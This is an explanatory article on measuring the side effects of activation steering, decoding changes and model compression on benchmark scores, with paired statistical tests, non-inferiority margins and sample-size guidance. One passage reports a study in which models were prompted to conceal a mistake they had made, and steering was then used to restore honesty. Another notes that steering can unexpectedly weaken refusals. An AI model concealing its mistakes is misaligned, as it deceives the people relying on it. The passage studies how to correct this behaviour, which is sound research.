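Comparing steering methods at only one strength each can be misleading. Suppose method A gains 1.3 points of concept expression with a composite loss of 0.12, and method B gains 0.6 with a loss of 0.08. B has the smaller loss at these strengths, but if A at a lower strength would also gain 0.6 and lose only 0.03, A is better for anyone who needs a gain of 0.6.

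SteerScope tests most adjustable methods at 14 strengths and plots the composite loss against concept expression. The height of each curve shows how much harm a method does for a given benefit. On both models, losses generally grew with the benefit. Methods that learn their directions through training usually had better curves than those that calculate them directly from activations.

The curves compare methods at layer 20 in both models, which is about three-quarters of the way through the 2B model and halfway through the 9B model. A method might do better at another layer, so the curves may not show each method's best performance.

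An earlier experiment found something closer to a threshold. In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) added vectors for anger, Christian evangelism and conspiracy theories to Gemma-2-2B. They made the vectors in four ways and tested the steered model on MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. With all four methods, scores stayed close to the baseline below a strength of 50, dropped sharply between 50 and 150, and then approached zero.

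MMLU has four options per question, so random guessing would score about 25%. A score near zero means that the model has mostly stopped giving a recognisable answer, so the end of the curve shows broken output more than lost knowledge. Soo and colleagues describe the text above 150 as absurdly incoherent. They used only the first five questions from each MMLU subject, 285 in all, which is enough to detect a collapse but not a drop of a point or two.

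The number 50 does not apply to other models or layers, because it depends on the size of the activations. Each new model needs its own sweep, because even after Ong and colleagues adjusted for that size, the strongest steering that left the text intact was 0.06 or less for every behaviour on Gemma-3-4B and at least 0.3 on Qwen2.5-7B.

Weak steering sometimes improved off-target scores. Soo and colleagues saw small MMLU-Pro gains at low strengths with three of their four methods and suggested that the vectors might act as helpful noise. SteerScope tested this idea directly by reversing the steering direction, which should also help if any small disturbance does. On the 2B model, the reversal removed the MMLU gains or turned them into losses, so the gains depended on which concept the researchers added, at least in the cases they tested.

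### Steering only the tokens that seem to need it

Another way to limit side effects is to leave most tokens alone. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, told models in the system prompt to hide a mistake they had made, then used steering to restore honesty. They trained a classifier on honest and dishonest answers, which gave them both a steering direction and a boundary between the two kinds of activation. They compared three methods:

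- Fixed steering adds the same vector to every token.
- Target steering finds tokens on the dishonest side of the boundary and moves all of them to one target value on the honest side.
- Mirror steering also moves only those tokens, but in proportion to their distance from the boundary.

If a token is 0.1 units on the dishonest side and the target is 10 units on the honest side, target steering moves the token by 10.1 units, while mirror steering moves it by 0.8 at the strength used for honesty.

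The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B. Judge models scored honesty and coherence from 0 to 100. The unsteered honesty score is for the model with the dishonest prompt.

| Method | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 94 | 82.2 |
| Fixed | 75 | 89 | about 69 |
| Target | 77 | 87 | 65.8 |
| Mirror | 62 | 89 | 78.9 |

Target steering lowered MMLU scores by 16 points, more than fixed steering did, even though it was designed to spare tokens that didn't need correction. This happened because, on Llama, the activations for ordinary exam questions were often on the dishonest side of the boundary or close to it, so the method moved neutral tokens a long way. Mirror steering classified many of the same tokens as slightly dishonest but barely moved them, and scores fell by only about 3 points.

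Results from the same methods on Qwen3.6-27B support this explanation. Target steering for honesty changed that model's MMLU score by at most about 0.6 points, so the large loss came from how the boundary fitted Llama, not from the method alone.

Mirror steering's advantage is partly due to weaker steering, though. It restored less honesty than target steering (62 against 77), and no setting stronger than the one in the table was tested, so it is unknown whether a stronger one would have matched 77 while keeping the MMLU score. The two methods were closer on MASK, a separate test of honesty, where target steering raised Llama's score from 53.6% to 81.2% and mirror steering raised it to 75.5%.

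Coherence was a poor indicator of the MMLU loss. Herbster and colleagues chose settings that kept at least 90% of the coherence the model had with an honest prompt, and target steering met that threshold. The model could still write fluent, well-organised answers while getting an additional one in six MMLU questions wrong. At higher strengths, fixed steering did much more damage, pushing MMLU accuracy below 25% when the target was compassion.

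### Sixty-seven behaviours, each measured against the others

SteerScope measures how steering affects results on a fixed set of tests, while Ong and colleagues measured how steering towards each behaviour affects the others. They listed 67 behaviours, including empathy, humour, clear code explanations and strictness about refusals, and tested Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Steering reliably changed the intended behaviour for 52 of the 67 on each Gemma model and 47 on Qwen. Their main results cover steering towards only the behaviours that it reliably changed, but include the effects on all 67.

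Some side effects can appear only on certain kinds of prompts. A request for a poem about autumn wouldn't normally be refused, so it can't reveal a change in refusals. The researchers therefore used 16 prompts from each of six settings: ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing and requests that might be harmful.

For each direction, they first found the range of strengths at which the text stayed readable. They then generated four answers to every prompt at each of five strengths across that range, from negative to positive. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The process required about 128,000 answers per model.

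The effect of one behaviour on another is calculated by fitting a straight line to each prompt's scores across the steering strengths, averaging the slopes over 96 prompts, and multiplying by the width of the range of strengths. If an empathy score rises steadily from 1.8 to 2.2 as the strength goes from −2 to +2, the slope is 0.1, the width is 4 and the effect is 0.4 points. The difference between the unsteered model and the strongest positive setting is half of that, 0.2 points.

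The researchers record these effects in a table they call a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. For each Gemma model, the matrix contains 3,432 pairs of different behaviours. If there were no side effects, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would still flag about 172 by chance. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter cut-off so that at most about 5% of the flagged effects should be false alarms.

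| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs tested | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,102 |
| Pairs with a significant effect | 1,124 (33%) | 1,676 (49%) | 1,562 (50%) |
| Median size of a significant effect | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Significant effects above half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength. This is good evidence that the effects depend on the particular direction and not merely on disturbing the model, although the control was small and used a single sampling seed. Matrices rebuilt from two separate halves of the prompts had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.86, depending on the model.

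The larger Gemma model had more side effects than the smaller one, but the researchers also steered it more strongly because its text stayed coherent at higher steering strengths. The comparison therefore doesn't show that larger models are more vulnerable.

Many of the effects come from a single pattern, in which answers become fuller or terser. This pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation in each matrix. For example, steering the 4B model towards minimal answers lowered its score for giving examples by 0.92 points. Length explains only part of the pattern, since a simple model based on answer length explained at most 19% of the variation. About half of the significant effects stayed largely the same after the researchers removed the main pattern.

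These changes occurred at steering strengths that passed a check for degenerate text. MMLU scores can stay flat below a threshold strength, as they did for Soo and colleagues, while a model becomes less cautious or offers more unrequested advice. Flat MMLU scores are therefore weak evidence that an intervention has no side effects.

### Effects that differ in reverse

Steering towards behaviour A can increase behaviour B even though steering towards B reduces A. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. Most of these reversals also appeared when the researchers split the prompts into random halves.

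Steering towards behaviour A can raise behaviour B even when steering towards B lowers A, because the direction that produces a behaviour can differ from the pattern later layers use to detect it. Suppose the steering directions for A and B are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and later layers measure A as the first activation minus the second, and B as half the first plus the second. One unit of steering towards A raises A by 1 and B by 0.5. One unit towards B raises B by 1.1 but changes A by 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.

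Some researchers had tried to predict side effects from cosine similarity, which measures how closely two directions align. In the example, it is 0.6 whichever behaviour comes first, so it can't predict an increase in one order and a decrease in the other. In the real matrices, ordinary cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation between pairs, and the best variant explained 23%. Similarity to the refusal direction also didn't reliably predict a change in refusals, so a direction that looks unrelated to refusal may still weaken it.

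### Forecasting a side effect before steering

Ong and colleagues propose a forecast that treats the two behaviours differently. It needs only ordinary answers from the unsteered model, between 1,288 and 2,039 of them in their tests. From these answers, they estimate two things: how a change at the steered layer carries through to a layer four or five further on, and which pattern of activations at that later layer accompanies each behaviour. The predicted effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

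(W · vᵢ) · rⱼ

where vᵢ is the steering direction, W is the estimated map between the two layers, and rⱼ is the pattern for behaviour j. A positive result predicts an increase and a negative one a decrease.

They tested the forecast on behaviours whose measured effects they had not used to choose its settings. Among the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68% of the time on Gemma-3-4B, 78% on Gemma-3-12B and 71% on Qwen2.5-7B. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50% to 58% of the time.

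Cosine similarity did nearly as well on this test, with 66%, 75% and 67%, and the differences between the two methods could be due to chance. The forecast was better at ranking a full set of side effects from largest increase to largest decrease, and it also covers behaviours that have no working steering direction. But its rankings correlated with the measured ones at only 0.27 to 0.39, although the measurements were repeatable enough to allow correlations of 0.79 to 0.91.

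The forecast also missed most of the largest effects. The tenth of pairs with the largest predictions contained only 18% to 23% of the pairs with the largest measured effects, though for those it got the direction right at least 90% of the time. A simpler rule, checking the behaviours that change most under other kinds of steering, was better at finding large effects, but unlike the forecast it needs measurements from earlier steering experiments. Either method could help a researcher with a limited budget decide what to test first, but the forecast is too incomplete to replace the tests.

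Both the matrix and the forecast depend on the judge. A second judge from another model family had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the first on the answers both scored. Agreement with people was less certain. One of the researchers rated examples of 15 important behaviours, starting from drafts written by a language model, and the judge's rankings met the agreed standard on only four. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 1.00 across behaviours, so some columns of the matrix are much more trustworthy than others.

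## Testing whether a drop is real

Many of the losses described so far are a few points or less, and some involve only a handful of questions. A score can fall that much by chance even if the intervention does no harm on average. Statistical tests estimate how likely such a drop would be by chance alone.

### Two scores on the same questions

Suppose a model answers 60% of 500 trivia questions correctly. Another 500 questions might be easier or harder, so this score has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or 2.2 points. If the modified model answered a separate set of 500 questions, the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of about 3.1 points (2.2 × √2), so a drop of 2.2 points could easily be due to chance.

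In a side-effect study, both runs answer the same questions. A hard set of questions lowers both scores, so much of this luck cancels out in the difference. In statistical terms, the scores A and B covary:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends comparing the results question by question. Suppose that out of N questions, the intervention turns b correct answers wrong and c wrong answers right. Questions with the same result in both runs don't affect the difference, so

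change = (c − b) / N

To find the standard error, give each lost question a value of −1, each gained question +1 and every other question 0. The average of these values is the change, and the average of their squares is the flip rate, (b + c)/N. Their variance is the flip rate minus the square of the change, which is usually tiny. The standard error of the change is therefore about

√(flip rate / N) = √(b + c) / N

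Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) calculate in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* that, with an accuracy of 50% and a flip rate of 10%, treating the two paired scores as independent makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large. A real loss can then look like noise.

The test they recommend is a version of one that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. If the intervention has no effect on average accuracy, a flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the chance of getting at least b heads in b + c tosses:

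p = Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), for k from b to b + c

Here C(b + c, k) is the number of ways to get k heads. This version is exact because it counts the possible outcomes instead of using a bell curve, and one-sided because it tests only for losses. A researcher equally interested in off-target gains can roughly double the smaller of the two one-sided p-values.

### Eleven fewer correct answers

Suppose a model answers 11 fewer of 500 questions correctly with an intervention than without it, a drop the size of the one O'Brien and Lewis found on OpenBookQA. The flips in this table are invented.

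| | Fewer flips | More flips |
|---|---|---|
| Lost (b) | 18 | 31 |
| Gained (c) | 7 | 20 |
| Change | −2.2 points | −2.2 points |
| Flip rate | 5.0% | 10.2% |
| Standard error | 1.0 point | 1.4 points |
| One-sided p-value | 0.022 | 0.080 |

In the first case, 25 tosses have 33,554,432 possible sequences, and 726,206 of them contain 18 or more heads, a probability of 0.0216. The same calculation for at least 31 heads in 51 tosses gives 0.0804. By the usual 5% standard, the first drop is statistically significant and the second isn't, although both papers would report the same two scores.

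The 5% significance threshold is only a convention. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, describes a gap of 0.46 points between two models on 10,042 questions. The gap was significant at that threshold under the approximate version of McNemar's test (p = 0.049) but not under the exact version (p = 0.054).

### Flips when nothing was meant to change

Kübler and colleagues tested the method on models modified to run more efficiently, mostly by storing numbers at lower precision. These changes involve compression and serving rather than decoding, but the test also applies to decoding because it needs only the right and wrong answers from two runs, however the runs differ.

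They used six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total: BBH (mixed reasoning problems), GPQA, IFEval, MATH, MMLU-Pro and MuSR (reasoning about long stories). These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which scored 42.43% in its baseline run on eight H100 graphics processors:

| Version | Lost | Gained | Flip rate | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same command run again | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | +0.02 | 0.63 |
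| One processor instead of eight | 302 | 305 | 2.4% | +0.01 | 0.56 |
| A different processor, the A100 | 327 | 363 | 2.7% | +0.14 | 0.92 |
| FP8, an 8-bit version of the model | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention and its stored data | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | −0.79 | 0.0000169 |
| 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.6% | −1.73 | under 10⁻¹⁴ |

The first three versions and a fourth, which used different serving software, should all have given the same answers as the baseline. The fourth had a flip rate of 2.8%. Rounding errors explain these flips, and also why greedy decoding isn't fully repeatable. Losses and gains were nearly balanced, and the test flagged none of the four.

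When the researchers ran the same command again, 6.6% of MATH answers and 0.6% of IFEval answers flipped, while none did on the other four benchmarks. MATH probably varied most because the model writes long solutions there, and one changed token can alter everything after it. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models on different hardware set-ups diverged within about the first 100 tokens on essentially every AIME problem. One remedy is software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests it handles at once. It slows the main calculations by about 20%, and different types of processor can still give different results.

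A precaution that takes less compute is to run the baseline twice and count the flips. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) combines these "null" runs with a test on a modified model known to be worse. If a test set-up shows a loss between the two baseline runs, or fails to detect the loss in the worse model, its other results aren't trustworthy.

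With 8-bit attention, the model lost 0.79 points, far more than the standard error of 0.19. Most of the net loss came from MATH and MMLU-Pro, while the MuSR score rose slightly. The FP8 version had almost as many flips but no net loss, because its gains matched its losses. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, the test detected a drop of only 0.29 points with 8-bit attention (p = 0.025).

A tiny p-value doesn't identify the cause of a drop. The 70B model's accuracy fell from 57% to 18% with 4-bit weights, but the drop was much smaller in a spot check with other serving software, so the researchers suspect a bug in the original software. The cause could also be a formatting failure, such as missing brackets around the answer.

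### Combining several benchmarks

Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine results from several tasks:

- The pooled test adds up the losses and gains from all tasks and applies McNemar's test to the totals. It works best when an intervention does a little harm everywhere.
- The largest-drop test calculates (b − c)/√(b + c) for each task and takes the highest value. It then simulates coin tosses for every task many times to see how often luck alone would produce a maximum that high. It works best when the damage is confined to one domain.
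- Fisher's method calculates a p-value for each task and adds up −2 ln p. If no task has changed, this sum follows a known distribution (chi-squared with twice as many degrees of freedom as there are tasks). Its performance was between the other two in simulations of both kinds of damage.

Another 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, known as w8a16, shows why the choice matters:

| Benchmark | Questions | Lost | Gained | Change |
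|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 5,761 | 79 | 83 | +0.07 |
| GPQA | 1,192 | 17 | 4 | −1.09 |
| IFEval | 541 | 30 | 26 | −0.74 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 303 | 270 | −0.66 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 138 | 163 | +0.21 |
| MuSR | 756 | 10 | 3 | −0.93 |
| All | 25,282 | 577 | 549 | −0.11 |

The pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21, because flips on MATH and MMLU-Pro far outnumbered the 21 on GPQA. The largest-drop test gave 0.014, and Fisher's method gave 0.013.

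This loss may not be real, though. The researchers tested 17 versions. Even if none were worse and the tests were independent, there would be a 21% chance of at least one p-value this low. GPQA also comes in three overlapping sets of 546, 448 and 198 questions, which add up to exactly 1,192, so the suite probably counted many questions two or three times. The test treats every question as independent, so these repeats would make the p-value too small.

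The pooled test should exclude the target task. If an intervention aimed at maths gains 50 maths answers and loses 30 trivia answers, a pool that includes both will show no loss. Gains on one off-target task can also hide losses on another, so the largest-drop test suits side effects like the one contrastive decoding seems to have on factual recall. The pooled test is still useful for detecting a small, general decline that no single benchmark is large enough to reveal.

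The researchers flag a version if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 0.05. In principle, this could raise the false alarm rate to 15%, although it was usually lower in their simulations.

They also suggest removing questions that rarely flip, since these cost money to run and add nothing to the test. They ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on MMLU-Pro at a temperature of 0.3 and dropped the questions whose result never changed. This removed almost half the benchmark but kept 2,116 of the 2,472 flips caused by 4-bit weights. The shortcut is riskier for decoding interventions. Contrastive decoding can turn an obvious correct answer into a wrong one, and the filter tends to drop questions with obvious answers because random noise is least likely to flip them.

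### Do flips matter if accuracy stays the same?

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) argue in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that accuracy hides important changes. They compared six compression schemes on seven tasks and found that accuracy stayed within about 2% of the original model's, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. They recommend reporting flips and the KL divergence between the original and compressed models' token probabilities.

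One explanation for the balance between losses and gains is that the model tends to be less confident when it answers wrongly. Its first and second choices are then close in probability, so a small disturbance can easily swap them. In one test of Llama 2 70B with 4-bit weights on MMLU, 13.2% of wrong answers changed, but only 5.0% of correct ones did. Some of the changed wrong answers became correct, which made up for the losses.

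Their evidence of harm comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations that GPT-4 scores out of ten. Llama 2 70B scored 7.43 originally and between 6.80 and 7.23 after compression. The researchers also read its answers and found that the 4-bit version often ignored instructions, such as a request to begin a story with a sentence the user had supplied.

Kübler and colleagues object that flips occur even when the model is unchanged, so a flip count needs a baseline. Dutta and colleagues had described accuracy differences of up to 2% as negligible and flip rates of 5% or more as significant. Using those thresholds to detect damage would flag the harmless FP8 version, which has a flip rate of 8.7%, and miss the real 0.29-point loss on the 70B model.

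That objection is convincing for accuracy on the tested benchmarks, but Dutta and colleagues were mainly concerned about other tasks, especially open-ended writing. One of Kübler and colleagues' own results gives this concern some support. When they scored written answers to TruthfulQA by word overlap with correct answers, an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B lost 1.0 point, a significant drop (p = 0.0014). None of the 8-bit versions of the model's weights had shown a significant loss in the pooled test on the six benchmarks.

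One compressed version of Llama 2 13B scored 6.86 on MT-Bench, above the original's 6.52, even though 9.3% of its correct MMLU answers and 17.2% of its wrong ones had changed. Dutta and colleagues attribute such gains to noise in GPT-4's scoring, but noise of that size could also explain some of the losses, so the MT-Bench evidence is weaker than it looks. They describe changed answers, or flips, as only a warning, which may or may not lead to visible harm.

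Later work supports this more modest claim. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, split the change in a score into two parts:

change = (flips / N) × (2f − 1)

If 100 of 1,000 answers flip between right and wrong, and half of them flip from wrong to right, the score doesn't change. If only 40% flip from wrong to right, the score falls by two points. One comparison covered 28 compressed versions of a Qwen model and 41 of the coding model Devstral. Versions with a higher KL divergence generally had lower scores, but only because the most damaged ones scored so badly. Among versions within 1% of the original's score, divergence had no significant correlation with quality. In a similar group of near-original Qwen versions, divergence closely tracked the number of flips.

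Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied a different kind of flip, a change in the most probable next token. Across 802 compressed or disturbed copies of 19 models, the share of tokens that flipped was close to the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in token probabilities. The median ratio was 1.05. KL divergence was less reliable for comparing results across models and texts. Among pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%, ranking by KL divergence gave the wrong order 11% of the time, compared with 1% for total variation.

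Even an accurate count of changed tokens doesn't show whether the answers got worse. Felicio compared two ways of removing weights from Gemma-3-4B that caused the same divergence on GSM8K and changed nearly the same number of tokens. One lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

Token flips and total variation aren't nearly equal for every decoding intervention. Halving the temperature in the earlier example raises Canberra's probability from 64% to 86%, a total variation of 22 points, but Canberra remains the most probable token. Developers of compressed models want to preserve the original model's answers, so every flip is at least a warning. Decoding interventions, however, are meant to change answers, often from wrong to right. Researchers studying decoding still need to count flips to calculate the uncertainty, but losses minus gains is the better measure of harm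 to accuracy.

### Several answers to each question

If an intervention or its baseline samples at random, one answer per question gives a noisy result. Averaging several answers per question reduces the noise within each question, but not the noise from which questions the benchmark happens to contain. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Two answers per question cut the variance of a score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), pairing can reduce much of the remaining noise from the choice of questions.

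Repeated answers to the same question don't count as extra questions. Suppose a researcher runs the example with 31 losses and 20 gains ten times under greedy decoding and gets identical answers each time. Counting the 500 questions as 5,000 gives 310 losses and 200 gains, and the p-value falls from 0.08 to less than one in a million, even though the repeat runs added no evidence.

Kübler and colleagues instead average the answers to each question, then compare the two averages with a permutation test:

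1. Subtract the baseline's average from the intervention's average for each question, and take the mean of these differences.
2. Reverse the sign of each question's difference at random, as if the two runs had swapped places on that question, and calculate the new mean.
3. Repeat step 2 many times. The p-value is the share of these random means that show a loss at least as large as the real one, with one added to both the count and the total.

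They applied the test to gpt-oss-20b, with 24 answers to each AIME and GPQA question. A repeat of the baseline scored 0.47 points higher than the original run. Cutting the model's context limit from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 lowered the score by 6.96 points, with a p-value of 0.00001, the lowest possible with 100,000 random reversals. The lower limit restricts reasoning length, so it is the closest comparison in the study to a decoding intervention. The test also works for partial credit and ratings from a judge model.

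Related questions cause the same problem as repeated answers, for example when several questions concern one passage or a benchmark translates each question into ten languages. Miller calculated that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test. The remedy is to treat each passage, or each question with all its translations, as one unit when calculating the standard error.

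Miller also warns against lowering the temperature just to make scores steadier, because that changes the model's behaviour. In a study of side effects, lowering the temperature would change the baseline or the intervention.

### Testing many tasks

A researcher who tests ten unaffected tasks at the 5% level has up to a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The three usual corrections differ in strictness. Suppose four tasks have p-values of 0.004, 0.014, 0.03 and 0.20:

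- Bonferroni's correction divides 0.05 by the number of tasks. Only 0.004 is below the resulting limit of 0.0125.
- Holm's correction starts with the smallest p-value and relaxes the limit at each step, from 0.05/4 to 0.05/3 and so on, until a result fails. It flags 0.004 and 0.014, then stops because 0.03 is above 0.025.
- The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Ong and colleagues used for their 67 behaviours, compares the p-values with 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05. It flags the first three.

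The Bonferroni and Holm corrections limit the chance of even one false alarm. Holm suits a firm claim that particular tasks got worse, and it always flags at least as many drops as Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg limits only the expected share of false alarms among the drops it flags, so it suits a broad search for side effects that the researcher will then test again.

In the example with 18 losses and 7 gains, the p-value of 0.022 would be significant if only one task were tested. If it were the smallest of three tasks' p-values, it would not be significant under any of these corrections, unless Benjamini–Hochberg was used and the other p-values were also low enough. Each intervention strength on each task is a separate test, so five strengths on ten tasks make 50 comparisons. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*,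 proposes a single statistical model for such sweeps, which keeps the pairing by question when more than two sets of scores share a benchmark.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can also hide real losses. Adding 20 irrelevant tasks makes the Bonferroni threshold much stricter, so a real loss on trivia is harder to detect. Researchers can avoid this by choosing a short list of main tasks in advance and treating the rest as exploratory.

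### Ruling out a loss that matters

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that an intervention is safe. With 31 losses and 20 gains, the drop isn't significant, but the true loss could easily be three or four points. Small tests rarely find significant losses, so a researcher who treated non-significance as evidence of safety would be more likely to call an intervention safe after testing it on fewer items.

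A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Before running anything, the researcher states a margin, the largest loss they would tolerate. The intervention passes if the data rule out a loss that large. With a one-sided 5% test, the condition is

change − 1.645 × standard error > −margin

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a stricter 2.5% level, which raises the critical value from 1.645 to 1.96. An equivalence test also rules out a gain larger than the margin, which matters for compression but rarely for side effects.

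The last column of this table gives the smallest loss that the data can rule out at the 5% level:

| Comparison | Questions | Lost | Gained | Change | p-value for a loss | Rules out losses above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical, fewer flips | 500 | 18 | 7 | −2.2 | 0.02 | 3.8 points |
| Hypothetical, more flips | 500 | 31 | 20 | −2.2 | 0.08 | 4.5 points |
| Hypothetical, equal scores | 500 | 25 | 25 | 0.0 | 0.56 | 2.3 points |
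| Llama 70B, 8-bit attention | 20,282 | 453 | 395 | −0.29 | 0.03 | 0.5 points |
| Llama 8B, FP8, all six tasks | 25,282 | 1,095 | 1,106 | +0.04 | 0.60 | 0.3 points |
| Llama 8B, FP8, IFEval only | 541 | 32 | 27 | −0.9 | 0.30 | 3.3 points |

With a two-point margin, even the test with equal scores fails, because 500 questions are too few with that many flips. The 70B model passes despite a statistically significant loss, because the loss is small. The FP8 version passes easily when all six tasks are pooled, but the IFEval results alone can't rule out a three-point loss in instruction following, so a pooled result isn't enough to clear each task separately.

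If the claim is that every task stays within its margin, every task has to pass its own test, so each needs enough questions. The corrections for multiple testing aren't necessary, because a harmful loss on one task still has at most a 5% chance of passing that task's test.

Setting the margin in advance prevents researchers from choosing one that their result already satisfies. *PRISM* (2026), a study of activation interventions, added a seven-point margin after its main results were known and labelled that analysis exploratory for this reason. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the tightest margin that the data support, as in the last column of the table, so that readers can apply their own tolerance.

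These practices are rare in the related field of compression. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was about as good as the original. None of the claims came with a margin set in advance or with the individual answers behind it. Singh also collected 1,707 comparisons from public records. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but some answers had still flipped in 128 of those 145.

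### How many questions are enough

The number of questions needed depends on the flip rate and the margin:

N = (1.645 + 0.842)² × flip rate / margin²

This formula gives an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test if the intervention causes no real loss, and about an 80% chance of detecting a real loss as large as the margin with a one-sided test. Singh uses the same formula for equivalence tests, but the chance of passing is then only about 60%, because the result has to stay within the margin on both sides.

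| Flip rate | 1-point margin | 2-point margin | 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,092 | 773 | 344 |
| 10% | 6,183 | 1,546 | 687 |
| 20% | 12,366 | 3,092 | 1,374 |

Halving the margin requires four times as many questions. A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily need more questions than an easier one. At the flip rates typical of compressed models, Singh gives 749 questions for a two-point margin on GPQA and 2,164 on MMLU, where more answers flip. Decoding interventions may require more questions than this. In Senthil Kumar's experiments, switching on thinking flipped between about 10% and 24% of IFEval results in the models listed earlier, compared with Singh's typical rate of about 5% for compression.

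Many common benchmarks are too small to detect small losses reliably. If 10% of answers flip, GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, can reliably detect only losses of about 5.6 points or more. That is too coarse to determine whether the 3.3-point loss from Talwar and colleagues' simple search was real. If 20% of answers flip, a single year's AIME, which has 30 problems, can reliably detect only losses of about 20 points or more with one answer per problem.

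Ordinary sample-size calculators can give the wrong answer for paired tests. In an example from Kotawala, comparing accuracies of 65% and 60% required 1,028 questions, but three of five common formulas and tools gave 515 after a standard adjustment for pairing. Calculating the sample size directly from the flip rate avoids this mistake. If no earlier study gives a suitable flip rate, a short trial on a few hundred questions can provide a rough estimate.

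## Choosing tasks and baselines, and reporting the change for every task

Statistical tests can detect losses only on the tasks the researcher chose, and only relative to the baseline the researcher chose.

### Choosing the tasks

A basic suite needs two tests from the target domain, one easier and one harder, because power sampling and low temperature have sometimes raised MATH500 scores while lowering AIME scores. It also needs at least one test each of factual recall, science, instruction following, open-ended writing and performance in another language. Larger versions of a test are usually worth running. If 10% of answers flip, the largest GPQA set, with 546 questions, can reliably detect a loss of about 3.4 points, compared with 5.6 for the Diamond set.

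Published test suites tend to have more tests close to the targeted task. *DyCon* (2026), a method for controlling the length of reasoning, uses twelve benchmarks, more than most. Seven test maths, and the others test science, code, commonsense and trivia. None tests instruction following, open-ended writing or another language. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) adds a creative writing benchmark to its maths, code and science tests to look for side effects on general capabilities, and reports that the model's writing held up. The addition is useful, but one writing test can't represent every other ability.

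The suite should also include tasks that the intervention might harm because of how it works:

| Intervention | Tasks to add |
|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding | Facts that a small model already knows, bare arithmetic |
| Sharpening | Questions on which the model's favourite answer is often wrong, several attempts per question |
| Repetition penalty | Problems whose solutions must repeat numbers or names |
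| Format mask | Answers that need characters the grammar restricts |
| Longer reasoning | Rules about exact form, questions the model should decline |
| Activation steering | Harmful and harmless requests, languages missing from the steering examples |

Researchers should settle the list before they see any results. Otherwise they could drop an inconvenient test, even without meaning to.

### What existing tools offer

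The LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source program from the research group EleutherAI, is probably the most practical starting point. It runs many benchmarks through one interface and saves the score for each question, which is necessary for a paired test. Version 0.4.8 added support for steering vectors. The program also gives a standard error for each task, but these errors don't take the pairing into account. Kübler and colleagues provide a script that runs their paired tests on the harness's output.

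Scores from different versions of the harness aren't always comparable. According to its release notes, the May 2026 version of *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026) fixes a bug that corrupted GPQA answers containing brackets. Other fixes affect MMLU-Pro and IFEval. A researcher who compares a new run with an old baseline could mistake the effect of one of these fixes for a side effect of the intervention, so both runs should use the same version.

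Some of the harness's multiple-choice tasks are scored by comparing the probabilities of the options, without generating any text. A sampling rule has no effect on these tasks, so an unchanged score is no evidence that the rule is harmless. To test the rule, the researcher needs a version of the task in which the model writes its answer.

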